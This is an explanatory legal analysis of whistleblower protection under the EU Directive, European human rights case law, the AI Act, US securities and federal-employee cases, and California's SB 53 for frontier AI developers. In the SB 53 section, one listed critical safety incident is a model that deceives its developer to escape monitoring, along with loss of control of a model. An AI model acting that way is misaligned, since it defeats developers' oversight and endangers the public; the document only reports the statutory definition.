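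Besides employees, the EU Whistleblower Directive can protect contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, former workers, and job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. A colleague who helps a whistleblower make the report can also claim protection. A contractor therefore avoids the dispute over employment status that can defeat a British application for interim relief.

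Reporters need reasonable grounds to believe, at the time of reporting, that their information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. Under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, reporters keep their protection if they make an honest mistake, and their motives are irrelevant. Protection covers reasonable suspicions without proof, but not unsubstantiated rumours. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly thinks that a product-safety rule governs the test is therefore still protected. This is useful for new products, whose legal status is often unclear.

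The manager whom the engineer suspects has a right to be heard, and authorities must protect the manager's identity while they investigate. States must penalise people who knowingly report false information, and must provide for compensation.

### Reporting to the company or to an authority

Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel and choose an impartial person or department to handle reports. The company has seven days to acknowledge a report. It then has three months to tell the worker what it has done or plans to do, and why. The engineer should therefore hear back by about day 98. The company does not have to finish its inquiry by then, so one that ends on day 120 could still comply.

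Workers may also go straight to a public authority. States must encourage them to try the company first if it can deal with the breach and they see no risk of retaliation, but protection does not depend on their doing so. The authority normally has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

Member states may let authorities close reports of clearly minor breaches and, when too many reports arrive, deal with serious ones first. Closing a minor report does not affect the reporter's protection, so this is a sensible answer to the worry about a flood of weak reports.

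### The employer has to explain itself

In a retaliation case, the worker only has to establish that they made a report under the Directive and then suffered some harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". The worker therefore does not have to prove that the report contributed to the harm, as the American contributing-factor test requires. But the Directive does not specify a standard of proof for the employer, while the American test requires clear and convincing evidence.

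The engineer's case could depend on a difference between the article and the recitals. Suppose the company checked the engineer's file access because of the report and found a real breach of its rules. Under the article, the company could argue that the breach justified dismissal. But according to the recitals, the company should have to show that its action "was not linked in any way" to the report, which it could not do here. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them as the articles do, so the outcome is uncertain.

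The Directive's definition of retaliation covers any act that is prompted by a report and may cause unjustified harm. Its examples include suspension, a bad reference, blacklisting and referral to a psychiatrist. The engineer's suspension on day 10 would count however short it was. A search of the engineer's records for grounds for dismissal might also count. American statutes generally do not prohibit such searches.

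### Interim relief on each country's terms

Article 21 requires states to give whistleblowers access to interim relief while legal proceedings continue, "in accordance with national law". The recitals cite the hardship a long case can cause, and describe orders to stop threats and harassment as well as orders to prevent dismissal. An engineer suspended on day 10 could therefore have grounds to ask for relief then, instead of waiting for dismissal as in Britain.

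The Directive sets no time limit for applying for interim relief and no standard of proof. It does not specify whether the worker gets the job back or only the pay, or who bears the cost if the worker eventually loses. Two states could therefore carry out the same duty with very different results. The engineer would probably be back on the payroll by about day 108 in a state that copied the rules for American miners, but might get nothing in one that copied Britain's test.

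The presumption of retaliation would help workers even under the British test, if judges applied it at the interim hearing. The British legal adviser Sarfraz had to show that he was likely to prove five separate points. Under the Directive, he would not have to prove two of them: his good faith and the reason for his dismissal. If a worker has a 90 percent chance of proving each point, the chance of proving them all is 59 percent with five points and 73 percent with three. The company could still defeat the application with good evidence of unrelated misconduct.

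The recitals also warn against letting employers pay compensation instead of taking a worker back, because large organisations might do so routinely, which would discourage future whistleblowers.

States may choose to let an authority certify that a worker qualifies for protection, which could make interim relief easier to get. At a short hearing, a judge could give the certificate more weight than either side's claims, and it would provide some of the screening that British tribunals lack. States may also choose to give whistleblowers financial help during legal proceedings, which could make interim relief less necessary. The engineer would get money without an early finding against the company, although taxpayers would bear the cost.

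### When a worker may go public

Article 15 protects workers who go public after an authority has failed to act, and in some circumstances it lets them go public immediately.

A worker who goes public after waiting for action on a report must have reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first. The company's silence is not enough by itself. The worker may go public if the authority takes no appropriate action within its three or six months. The table shows roughly when the engineer could do so.

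| What the engineer does | If the authority has three months | If the authority has six months |
|---|---|---|
| Reports straight to the authority on day 0 | Day 91 | Day 182 |
| Reports to the company on day 0 and the authority on day 35 | Day 126 | Day 217 |
| Reports to the company on day 0, waits for its deadline, then reports to the authority on day 98 | Day 189 | Day 280 |

An engineer who gives the company its full time to respond must therefore wait 98 days longer to warn the public. That is a reason to report a serious danger to the authority early, even if the company seems willing to investigate.

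The engineer cannot go public just because the authority reached a disappointing conclusion. The recitals call for judging the authority's response by objective criteria, and even closing a case as clearly minor can be appropriate. If the authority examined the test competently and found it sound, the engineer could not use this route. The engineer probably could not use it either if the authority was still actively investigating at the deadline.

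A worker may go public without reporting to anyone first if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". Examples are an emergency, a risk of irreversible damage, and physical harm to a person. If the altered test concerned the brakes of a car already on the road, the engineer could probably go to a newspaper on day 0, but if the car was still a year from sale, they would normally have to start with the authority.

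A worker may also bypass the authority if reporting to it carries a risk of retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because the authority might be colluding with the company or someone might destroy the evidence. The engineer could argue that whoever altered the results might also delete the originals. The poor prospect must result from "the particular circumstances of the case", so general distrust of regulators would not be enough, but the engineer's argument would be much stronger if files had already begun to disappear.

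The exception for retaliation is harder to understand. Most people who report a serious breach run some risk of it, and going to a newspaper hardly reduces that risk. Read literally, the exception would let many workers skip the authority, so courts will probably look for an unusual risk, such as an official who is likely to reveal the worker's name to the company.

Despite these uncertainties, Article 15 lets the engineer work out how long to wait before going public and lets the company estimate when a story could lawfully appear.

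### Documents, trade secrets and classified information

Even when reporters may go public, they escape liability for breaking confidentiality only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. The recitals exclude "superfluous information" from this protection. The engineer could probably publish the original and altered results side by side, but publishing the product's source code, or instructions for exploiting the fault, would be much harder to justify if the results alone revealed the alteration.

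A worker who meets the same conditions may lawfully disclose trade secrets, and can use the Directive as a defence if the company sues. Authorities that receive trade secrets may use or disclose them only as needed to follow up the report. Companies cannot avoid these rules with a non-disclosure agreement or by requiring private arbitration, because workers cannot sign away their rights under the Directive.

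The Directive also protects workers from liability for acquiring information, unless the way they got it was a crime in itself. According to the recitals, they may copy documents or take them off the premises in breach of their contracts, and they may read a colleague's emails or open files that they do not normally use. They remain liable under national criminal law for hacking or trespass.

This could undermine the company's stated reason for dismissing the engineer. If "mishandling information" meant copying the test files for the report, the company would be punishing conduct that the Directive protects. The company could still act against the engineer for copying any unrelated designs.

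The Directive does not change national or EU rules on classified information, so an engineer who publishes classified details of a defence product cannot rely on the immunity described above. A company cannot bring its own files under this exception by marking them "confidential". The Directive also preserves the confidentiality of lawyers' and doctors' communications.

### The European Court of Human Rights

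The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, hears complaints against governments under the European Convention on Human Rights. It has developed its own test for workers who disclose confidential information.

The test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' 2008 judgment in *Guja v. Moldova*. Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, gave a newspaper two letters in which politicians appeared to interfere in criminal proceedings against police officers. According to 5RB's *Guja v Moldova*, the office dismissed him because the letters were secret and he had not consulted other departments. The court unanimously found that the dismissal violated his freedom of expression and awarded him €10,000 in damages plus costs.

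In whistleblower cases, the European Court of Human Rights considers six factors: whether the worker had another way to raise the matter, the public interest in the information, its authenticity, the harm to the employer, the worker's good faith, and the severity of the punishment. The court applied this test in a case involving a private company in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023).

Raphaël Halet worked for the accountancy firm PwC in Luxembourg. In 2012, after the press reported on tax deals PwC had arranged for multinational companies, he gave a journalist 14 tax returns and two letters. PwC dismissed him in 2014 and obtained permission to register a €10 million mortgage on his assets, though it limited its claim to one euro. The Luxembourg courts convicted him and eventually fined him €1,000.

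The Grand Chamber, the court's most senior panel, ruled in Halet's favour by 12 votes to five. PwC's conduct was legal, so reporting it inside the firm would have achieved little. The majority accepted that he had taken data, breached professional secrecy and harmed the firm's clients, but found that the public interest outweighed all of this. It criticised the Luxembourg courts for defining the public interest too narrowly and considering only the harm to PwC. *Halet v Luxembourg*, a summary by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), notes that the court also thought dismissing and convicting a whistleblower would deter others.

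The court's test and the Directive would treat the engineer differently in several respects.

| Question | Directive | Court's test |
|---|---|---|
| Must the report concern a breach? | Yes, of EU law or its purpose | No, a matter of public interest can be enough |
| When can the worker go public? | When Article 15 allows it | Usually as a last resort, depending on the circumstances |
| Does motive matter? | No | Yes, a personal grievance weakens the case |
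| Does harm to the employer matter? | Not if the worker meets the conditions | Yes, the judges weigh it against the public interest |

Unlike the Directive, the court could therefore protect a warning about a danger that no law yet forbids. It also accepts that a worker who carefully checked the information may still be wrong. But its test is much less predictable than the Directive's, because the engineer has to guess how judges will weigh six factors years later. *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023), published on the constitutional law blog *Verfassungsblog*, argued that the *Halet* judgment still fell short.

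Weighing the harms at least lets judges take account of dangerous technical detail. They could protect an engineer who described a flaw but not one who published a working attack, if a description would have served the public just as well.

Halet won at the European Court of Human Rights more than eight years after his dismissal, too late for the ruling to protect him in the interim. The court influences interim protection mainly through national judges, who have to apply its whistleblower test in earlier proceedings.

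### How the AI Act connects to the Directive

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Under Article 87, the Directive applies to people who report breaches of the Act, so an engineer who reports one does not also have to show a breach of product-safety law.

This protection began on 2 August 2026. The original *Article 113* set that as the Act's general starting date and did not list Article 87 among the exceptions. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI systems, but did not change Article 87 or the general date. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that dates the amendment does not address stay the same.

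However, the postponement affects what workers can report. Most requirements for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a company that fails to meet them is not breaking the Act. An engineer who reports the failure may need to show that it breaks another EU law, or that a breach is very likely once the requirements apply.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply. The explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that a model posing systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity. It adds that the employee is protected only if their relationship with the company falls under EU law. An engineer employed in California could therefore report to European officials but would have to rely on American law for protection against dismissal.

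### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act, runs its own reporting channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models or to providers of AI systems that the Office supervises. They can report in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names. The Office also has a complaints tool open to people and organisations generally, but those complaints are not anonymous, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

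The Commission opened the whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025). For more than eight months, it invited reports from people whom the Directive did not automatically protect. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, pointed out that some of them might already have protection if another EU law covered the violation. But workers should not have to settle that legal question before reporting a danger, and the Commission would have done better to start the protection and the tool together.

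eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the response times. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days, and within fourteen it tells the reporter whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. If the engineer worked for a European AI developer and used the tool on day 0, a Monday, the Office would confirm receipt by day 9 and accept or decline the case by day 18. Under the Directive, reports to EU bodies count in the same way as reports to national authorities, so the engineer could go public after about day 91 or day 182 if the Office took no appropriate action.

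Anonymity makes retaliation less likely but can complicate a later claim, because the engineer has to show that they made the report. Under the recitals, authorities should provide proof of a report when a worker needs it. Even so, an engineer who uses the tool should keep the confirmation of receipt.

The July 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises directly. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, demand access to a system and order the company to preserve data. If it acted quickly on the engineer's report, it could secure the original test results before the company finished its own inquiry. Doing so would make it harder for the engineer to justify going public at once on the ground that someone might destroy the evidence.

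The AI Office has no power to order the company to pay or reinstate the engineer. The engineer would have to apply to a national court for that and meet that country's own test for interim relief.

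## Confidential documents and public disclosure: the Facebook files and the air marshal case

Article 15 of the EU Directive lets workers calculate when they may lawfully warn the public. American law has no such timetable, and it rarely protects a private-sector employee who goes to a newspaper. Federal employees have more freedom to speak to the press, unless a law specifically forbids the disclosure. Frances Haugen's leak of internal research from Facebook raised most of the open questions about private-sector employees. The leading case on federal employees concerns Robert MacLean, an air marshal who told a reporter about a text message.

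### Haugen's route

Haugen, a Facebook product manager, began talking to *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2020. Before leaving the company in May 2021, she secretly copied a large collection of internal documents. According to Arbel (2021), in *Could Facebook sue whistleblower Frances Haugen?*, Haugen's lawyers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave redacted documents to Congress and informed officials in California. The *Journal* began publishing its stories in mid-September 2021, and in October Haugen revealed her identity on television and testified in the Senate.

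Her lawyer, John Tye, told her to go to the SEC. In The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021), he recalls that she hesitated because she didn't want to be the company's adversary. He argued that a complaint to the SEC would protect her from retaliation, and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to act. The eight complaints alleged that Facebook had misled investors, because the SEC polices what companies tell investors and has no general power over dangerous products. Just Security suggested that Facebook might have more to fear from the SEC than from Congress. But the SEC could punish a company for hiding a danger without making the company fix it.

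The table shows how far American law protected each step, assuming that Haugen reasonably believed Facebook had broken securities law.

| Haugen's step | Protection |
|---|---|
| Copying the documents | Uncertain, because courts disagree about what a worker may take |
| Complaining to the SEC | Yes, under the Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley Acts |
| Giving documents to Congress | Yes, under Sarbanes-Oxley |
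| Informing California officials | Immunity from trade secret claims, if she did so in confidence |
| Giving documents to *The Wall Street Journal* | Probably none |

Haugen had already left Facebook, so she had no job for interim protection to preserve, and her main risk was a lawsuit. Tye expected courts to protect former employees too, as they had under other statutes, but he worried that even a frivolous suit could ruin her. Facebook had not sued her when she testified. One executive repeatedly called the documents "stolen", and another promised only that the company would never retaliate against someone "for speaking to Congress", which did not cover speaking to the *Journal*.

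### Why the SEC has to hear first

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC recovers with their help, and it forbids retaliation against them. A worker who qualifies can sue in federal court without going through the Labor Department and can recover double back pay. The Act doesn't provide preliminary reinstatement.

Whistleblower protection can depend on who receives the report. Digital Realty Trust fired Paul Somers, a vice-president, in 2014 after he reported possible securities violations to senior managers. According to MTSU's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, he had not told the SEC and had not filed a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint within 180 days. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. The Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and the ABA Journal reports that Justice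 Ginsburg also applied this definition to the ban on retaliation.

Like Somers, the engineer in the hypothetical case told only the company on day 0. Sarbanes-Oxley would still cover that internal report if it concerned fraud at a listed company, but to gain Dodd-Frank's protection, the engineer would have to write to the SEC before the suspension on day 10. The ruling therefore gives employees a reason to go to the SEC immediately, even at companies that might have dealt with the problem themselves.

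A worker who talks to a journalist before reporting to the SEC can also lose the reward. Schepis (2025) explains that if the SEC reads the article and contacts the worker, it does not count the information as "voluntary" and refuses to pay, even if the worker cooperates fully.

### The Boeing auditors who spoke to a newspaper

The clearest ruling on leaks to the press came ten years before Haugen's leak. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann audited the computer controls behind Boeing's financial reports. In 2007 they complained to managers about pressure to approve those controls and about software they believed let unauthorised users change audit ratings. A reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* contacted both men in April, but they hoped to settle the matter internally. Neumann talked to her in May after she came to his home. Tides sent her emails and internal documents in July, after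 a bad performance review.

The newspaper reported that Boeing could not show it protected its computer systems from manipulation and theft. Boeing had begun monitoring the men's computers and email, and it suspended and then dismissed both of them for releasing information without permission.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Boeing. In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, Silverman (2011) wrote that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to federal agencies, to Congress and to supervisors or others in the company who can investigate. The auditors argued that it also protects disclosures to the press, because a newspaper story may bring information to Congress or a regulator. Silverman called this reading "boundless", since it would protect a disclosure to almost anyone.

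This ruling would have been a serious obstacle for Haugen because Facebook is based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. Arbel found that no court had ruled on whether Dodd-Frank protects leaks to the press. She also quotes the whistleblower lawyer David Colapinto, who argued that Sarbanes-Oxley copies older environmental and nuclear laws under which the Labor Department had protected such leaks. The Ninth Circuit left one argument open, based on a clause the auditors had not relied on.

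The auditors' earlier complaints to managers could have earned protection, but the auditors still lost their jobs because Boeing could cite the leak as a separate reason to fire them. An engineer whose internal report is well protected takes the same risk by calling a newspaper.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

Most technology workers sign agreements to keep their company's information secret. But under SEC Rule 21F-17, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule could also apply to exit agreements like OpenAI's if they discourage such reports. It doesn't cover conversations with journalists or other regulators.

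The SEC has also applied the rule to restrictions on a worker's computer access. After an employee of the technology company NS8 sent the SEC a tip, an executive named Hansen restricted the employee's access to company systems and monitored their activity there. The SEC found that he had broken the rule. A&O Shearman's *SEC Commissioner Dissent Highlights Challenges In Responding To Whistleblowers* describes Commissioner Hester Peirce's objection that the restrictions did not stop the employee from contacting the SEC and were a reasonable way to prevent leaks.

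Peirce's argument matters for paid leave without access, because a company could not offer such leave if every restriction counted as an obstacle. But NS8 was a poor case for making it. According to Cooley PubCo (2022), Hansen allegedly wanted the restriction to look like an error, and he left the employee's computer and password in the chief executive's office. The chief executive then fired the employee. A company that states its security reasons openly, keeps paying the worker and leaves them free to talk to the SEC would have a much better defence.

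Trade secrets have their own rule, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), which Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *18 U.S.C. § 1833* reproduces. It gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal, and it extends to contractors and consultants. An employer that does not notify a worker of this immunity in their confidentiality contract cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that worker under the federal trade secret statute.

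The immunity would cover the engineer who privately shows a regulator the altered results, but only if the engineer suspects a breach of law. It would not cover a warning about a product that is dangerous but legal. "Government official" means a federal, state or local official, so the immunity does not protect an American engineer who sends trade secrets to the EU's AI Office. It also does not excuse hacking into files.

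Haugen's disclosures to the *Journal* fell outside this immunity. A lawyer quoted by the National Law Review saw "a clear issue for her" under trade secret law if the documents contained trade secrets. Facebook could also have disputed whether she had disclosed her documents for Congress "in confidence", because 17 news organisations, including CBS News, reviewed redacted versions of them.

### Taking more documents than the report needs

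Workers often copy documents because they expect managers to deny the problem or destroy the evidence. Courts disagree on how much workers may take. Daily Journal's *What confidential documents may a whistleblower take* found that some judges dismiss employers' claims over taken documents, some ask whether taking them was reasonable, and others let the claims proceed.

Charles Erhart's case shows how the test of reasonableness works. Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI, an internet bank in San Diego, reported suspected wrongdoing to the bank's federal regulator and later sued the bank for retaliation. The next day, *The New York Times* ran a story about the suit, and shares in the bank's parent company fell 30 percent. According to the court's order in *Erhart v BofI* (2017), the bank countersued, accusing him of publishing confidential information and deleting hundreds of files from his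 work laptop.

The judge treated Erhart's disclosures differently depending on who received them. Public policy clearly protected his report to the regulator, despite his confidentiality agreement. He could use confidential documents in his public lawsuit if this was reasonably necessary. But if he had leaked to the press, which he denied, he would have no whistleblower defence, according to Money Laundering News' *Bank whistleblower suits highlight limits of employee confidentiality agreements* (2017).

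The judge left a jury to decide whether the documents Erhart copied were "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations. The bank had not shown a "wholesale stripping" of its files, according to JD Supra. Zuckerman Law reports that Erhart said each document related to a specific allegation and that he had opened them all properly as part of his job.

Other courts have been stricter. In 2007 a federal judge in Virginia, applying California law, held that employees may not take proprietary documents merely because they might help expose a violation. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit declined to create a whistleblower exception for an employee of General Dynamics who had broken a confidentiality agreement, according to JD Supra.

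Under the test in Erhart's case, the engineer could probably defend copying the original results, the altered results and the log of the change, but probably not the whole project folder. Giving a regulator a list of the relevant files, with their dates and locations, would be less risky. But that works only if the regulator can demand the files and does so before anyone deletes them.

A worker who eventually wins may still face large legal bills first. The bank's chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, sued Erhart separately over documents that contained his personal information. Oncidi (2024) reports in *Garrabrants v. Erhart, 2023 WL 9016436 (Cal. Ct. App. 2023)* that a jury awarded Garrabrants $1,502, and the trial court added more than $1.3 million in legal fees. A California appeals court reversed the judgment in 2023, in part because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that Erhart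 needed to believe the documents might disappear if he left them where they were.

A worker cannot predict on day 0 how a jury will judge each document, and interim pay would not cover a bill of that size. A statute could reduce this uncertainty by protecting any document that a reasonable person would have thought necessary to the report.

### The air marshal

On 26 July 2003, the Department of Homeland Security issued a confidential warning that al-Qaeda planned to hijack passenger planes, perhaps before the end of the summer. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed all the air marshals it employed to guard flights. A few days later it sent MacLean a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. He thought this was dangerous. He also thought it was illegal, because federal law required marshals on high-risk flights and gave priority to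 long nonstop ones.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) recounts that MacLean first asked a supervisor, who said the agency had no money left for hotels. He then called the office of the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, where an agent told him there was "nothing that could be done". After that, he told a reporter at MSNBC. Several members of Congress criticised the cancellations after the story appeared, and within 24 hours the TSA put marshals back on the flights.

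In 2004, MacLean appeared on television in disguise to criticise the marshals' dress code, and colleagues recognised his voice. During the investigation that followed, he admitted he was the source of the earlier disclosure, which the TSA had not known. The TSA fired him for that disclosure in April 2006.

The statute for federal employees protects "any disclosure" that they reasonably believe reveals a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It doesn't require disclosure to a particular recipient, so it can cover disclosures to the press. But it excludes disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". MacLean accepted in the Supreme Court that TSA regulations prohibited his disclosure, so the dispute was whether a regulation counts as "law".

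Seven of the nine justices held that a regulation does not count as "law" under the whistleblower statute. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same sentence, so it must have meant something narrower by "law" alone. He added that if regulations counted, an agency could escape the statute by writing a regulation against whistleblowing. The government also relied on the Act that required the TSA to make these regulations. Roberts replied that the Act itself prohibited nothing, because it left the agency to decide which disclosures would harm security.

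Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justice Kennedy, agreed that regulations are not "law" but thought that Congress had prohibited the disclosure by ordering the TSA to prevent it. She noted that slightly different wording in the Act would probably have reversed the result. MacLean's protection therefore depended on a drafting choice that had little to do with how dangerous his disclosure was.

The ruling came almost nine years after MacLean's dismissal, and other parts of his claim were still undecided. It also does not apply to private employees, and an engineer at a software company who did what MacLean did would have no comparable federal protection.

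### Severity and working detail

During the case, the government conceded that the TSA did not have to stop an employee from revealing that marshals would be absent from important flights, so long as the employee did not specify which flights. The public can learn that a danger exists and how serious it is without learning the information someone would need to exploit it.

| Level of detail | Altered safety test | Air marshals | Flaw in encryption |
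|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Someone changed the results | Important flights lack marshals | Some widely used encryption is weak |
| Severity | The brakes could fail | The gap coincides with a hijacking alert | How soon attackers could use the flaw |
| What is affected | The model and software version | The routes | The algorithm |
| How to exploit it | A way to trigger the failure remotely | Flight numbers and dates | The method of attack |

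On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that stopped after the second level. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for quantum-resistant encryption. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

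People could act on the warning without the missing detail, because the remedy was to move to the newer standards sooner, whichever algorithm was weak. Both companies brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

But severity is hard to convey without detail. On 2 December, three federal bodies jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. It adds that Bitcoin depends on a particular kind of mathematics and that the companies did not say whether the flaws affect it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate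 threat’* (2026) took the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent, but its readers could not check this.

Outside experts can sometimes check a flaw without publishing it. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) discusses an attack that Anthropic's model found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. Anyone given the attack code can confirm that it recovers keys and signs messages. For a complete attack like this, an expert could instead choose a message and ask the finder to forge a signature on it, which would prove that the attack works without revealing how. Partial attacks are harder to verify because experts may need to study the argument.

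Anthropic had published its methods in that case, and its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the attacks did not affect any system in use. The danger of publishing working detail thus depends on how many people still rely on the flawed system and how long it takes to fix. The TSA closed its gap in a day, which left a hijacker little time to use the MSNBC story. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and an attacker with the method could use it throughout.

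### Whether the law should protect public disclosure

MacLean's experience is the best argument for protecting employees who go to the press. He tried two official routes, and both failed. Publicity got the marshals back on their flights within a day. Haugen's leaks also put pressure on Congress and regulators. If the law protected only disclosures made through official channels, the organisation at fault, or an agency with no interest in the problem, could keep a danger secret indefinitely.

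The government argued in MacLean's case that protecting him would leave sensitive information to the judgment of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees, most of whom would not know why the agency had made a decision. Roberts called the concern legitimate but left it to Congress and the president. The concern also applies to software companies, where an engineer may not know that colleagues have already fixed a flaw, or that a harmless-looking log reveals how to exploit it. Once attackers have read the information, no later ruling can undo the disclosure. MacLean's disclosure turned out well, but that is weak evidence about the next one, which could reach an attacker before anyone fixes the problem.

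Harm to a company from its competitors deserves less weight because it is mostly financial and a court can order compensation, whereas an attack may kill people who had no part in the dispute. Companies also define their secrets very broadly. Boeing's policy presumed that all its non-public information was proprietary, confidential or a trade secret. If a label like that could remove legal protection from a public warning, almost no disclosure of internal evidence of danger would be protected. Gantt, writing about AI whistleblower laws, accepts that companies have legitimate interests in trade secrets that legislators must balance against disclosure. Those interests justify withholding a design from the public, but not hiding its dangers.

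Disclosing how severe a danger is without giving the working detail therefore removes much of the conflict, but not all of it. As the marshals' case shows, even a general warning can help an attacker. An employee who withholds the detail is also easier to dismiss as mistaken than two large companies that have already persuaded the government.

### Ways to warn without publishing the detail

The law could direct whistleblowers to give the full evidence to a cleared recipient, an official with permission to see secret material and enough expertise to judge it. The trade secret immunity already encourages this, and it can keep the details from attackers. But the recipient may do nothing, as the inspector general's office did when MacLean called. A regulator may also lack the expertise to understand a new kind of software. Private evaluators may have it, but the immunity does not cover disclosures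 to them. And if only the company and a few officials know about a flaw, outsiders cannot tell whether they are handling it well.

Redaction lets more people see the evidence. Haugen's lawyers removed the names of Facebook users and lower-level employees before giving documents to Congress, according to Udayavani. Redaction is expensive, and her lawyers' organisation spent well over $250,000 on her case, including the redaction, lawyers and security. A line of code that would help an attacker is also harder for a lawyer to spot than a name. If the lawyer removes too much, readers cannot check the whistleblower's claim, and the company can say that the remaining passages are misleading.

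In a staged release, the public learns of the danger first and gets the working detail after a fix. The joint statement resembles the first stage, but the companies set no date for a second. Whoever controls the timetable can keep postponing the second stage, especially if the detail would be embarrassing. A fixed deadline would prevent that, but it could expose people who have not yet installed the fix. While the detail is withheld, someone else may discover the same flaw.

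The law could also protect **public disclosure after official inaction**, as the EU's Article 15 does. This gives officials a reason to act and protects the worker if they don't. But a fixed waiting period can be far too long. A three-month wait would have kept MacLean silent until the autumn, after both the cancelled missions and the period named in the hijacking warning, unless the rule had an exception for imminent danger like Article 15's. The wait can also be too short for a difficult investigation, and a worker outside a confidential inquiry may mistake silence for inaction. The worker would still have to leave out any attack method, because officials' failure to act does not make it safer to publish.

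## California's law for frontier AI developers

Unlike most of the American laws described so far, California's newest whistleblower law would sometimes help an engineer who warns that an AI model is dangerous but legal. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, which makes developers of the most powerful AI models publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also added two sections on whistleblowers, 1107 and 1107.1, to the state's Labor Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

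If a developer punishes an employee for a protected report, the employee can ask a judge for a temporary order while the retaliation case continues. The employee only has to show "reasonable cause" to believe that the developer retaliated. Before SB 53, any California employee who reported a breach of law could already seek this order. SB 53 extended it to employees who warn about dangers that don't involve a breach of law, but only if they hold certain jobs and the danger is very large.

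### Which employees the law covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the think tank Institute for Law and AI, listed two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. SpaceX bought xAI the following month, so xAI probably counts as large now too.

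Section 1107, which FindLaw reproduces, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this causes injury, death or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
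- the developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

LawAI points out that this definition could cover most of a company's security staff, since they guard the weights, or only the few people on a safety team who work on catastrophic risks, and courts may have to decide which. The definition excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack models to find faults. Some contractors who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are really employees.

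The law can protect employees who report a danger before any harm occurs. A provision in section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, covers reports of activities that "pose a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, concluded that the law protects hardly any reports made before harm occurs, because three of the four incidents it lists involve actual harm. That conclusion misreads the law, because the list determines which jobs qualify, and the separate provision determines what those employees may report.

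Other employees can rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, but only to report a breach of law.

| What the employee reports | Covered employee | Any other employee |
|---|---|---|
| A breach of SB 53 | Protected | Protected |
| A breach of another law | Protected | Protected |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected |
| A smaller danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Not protected |

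### How large the danger has to be

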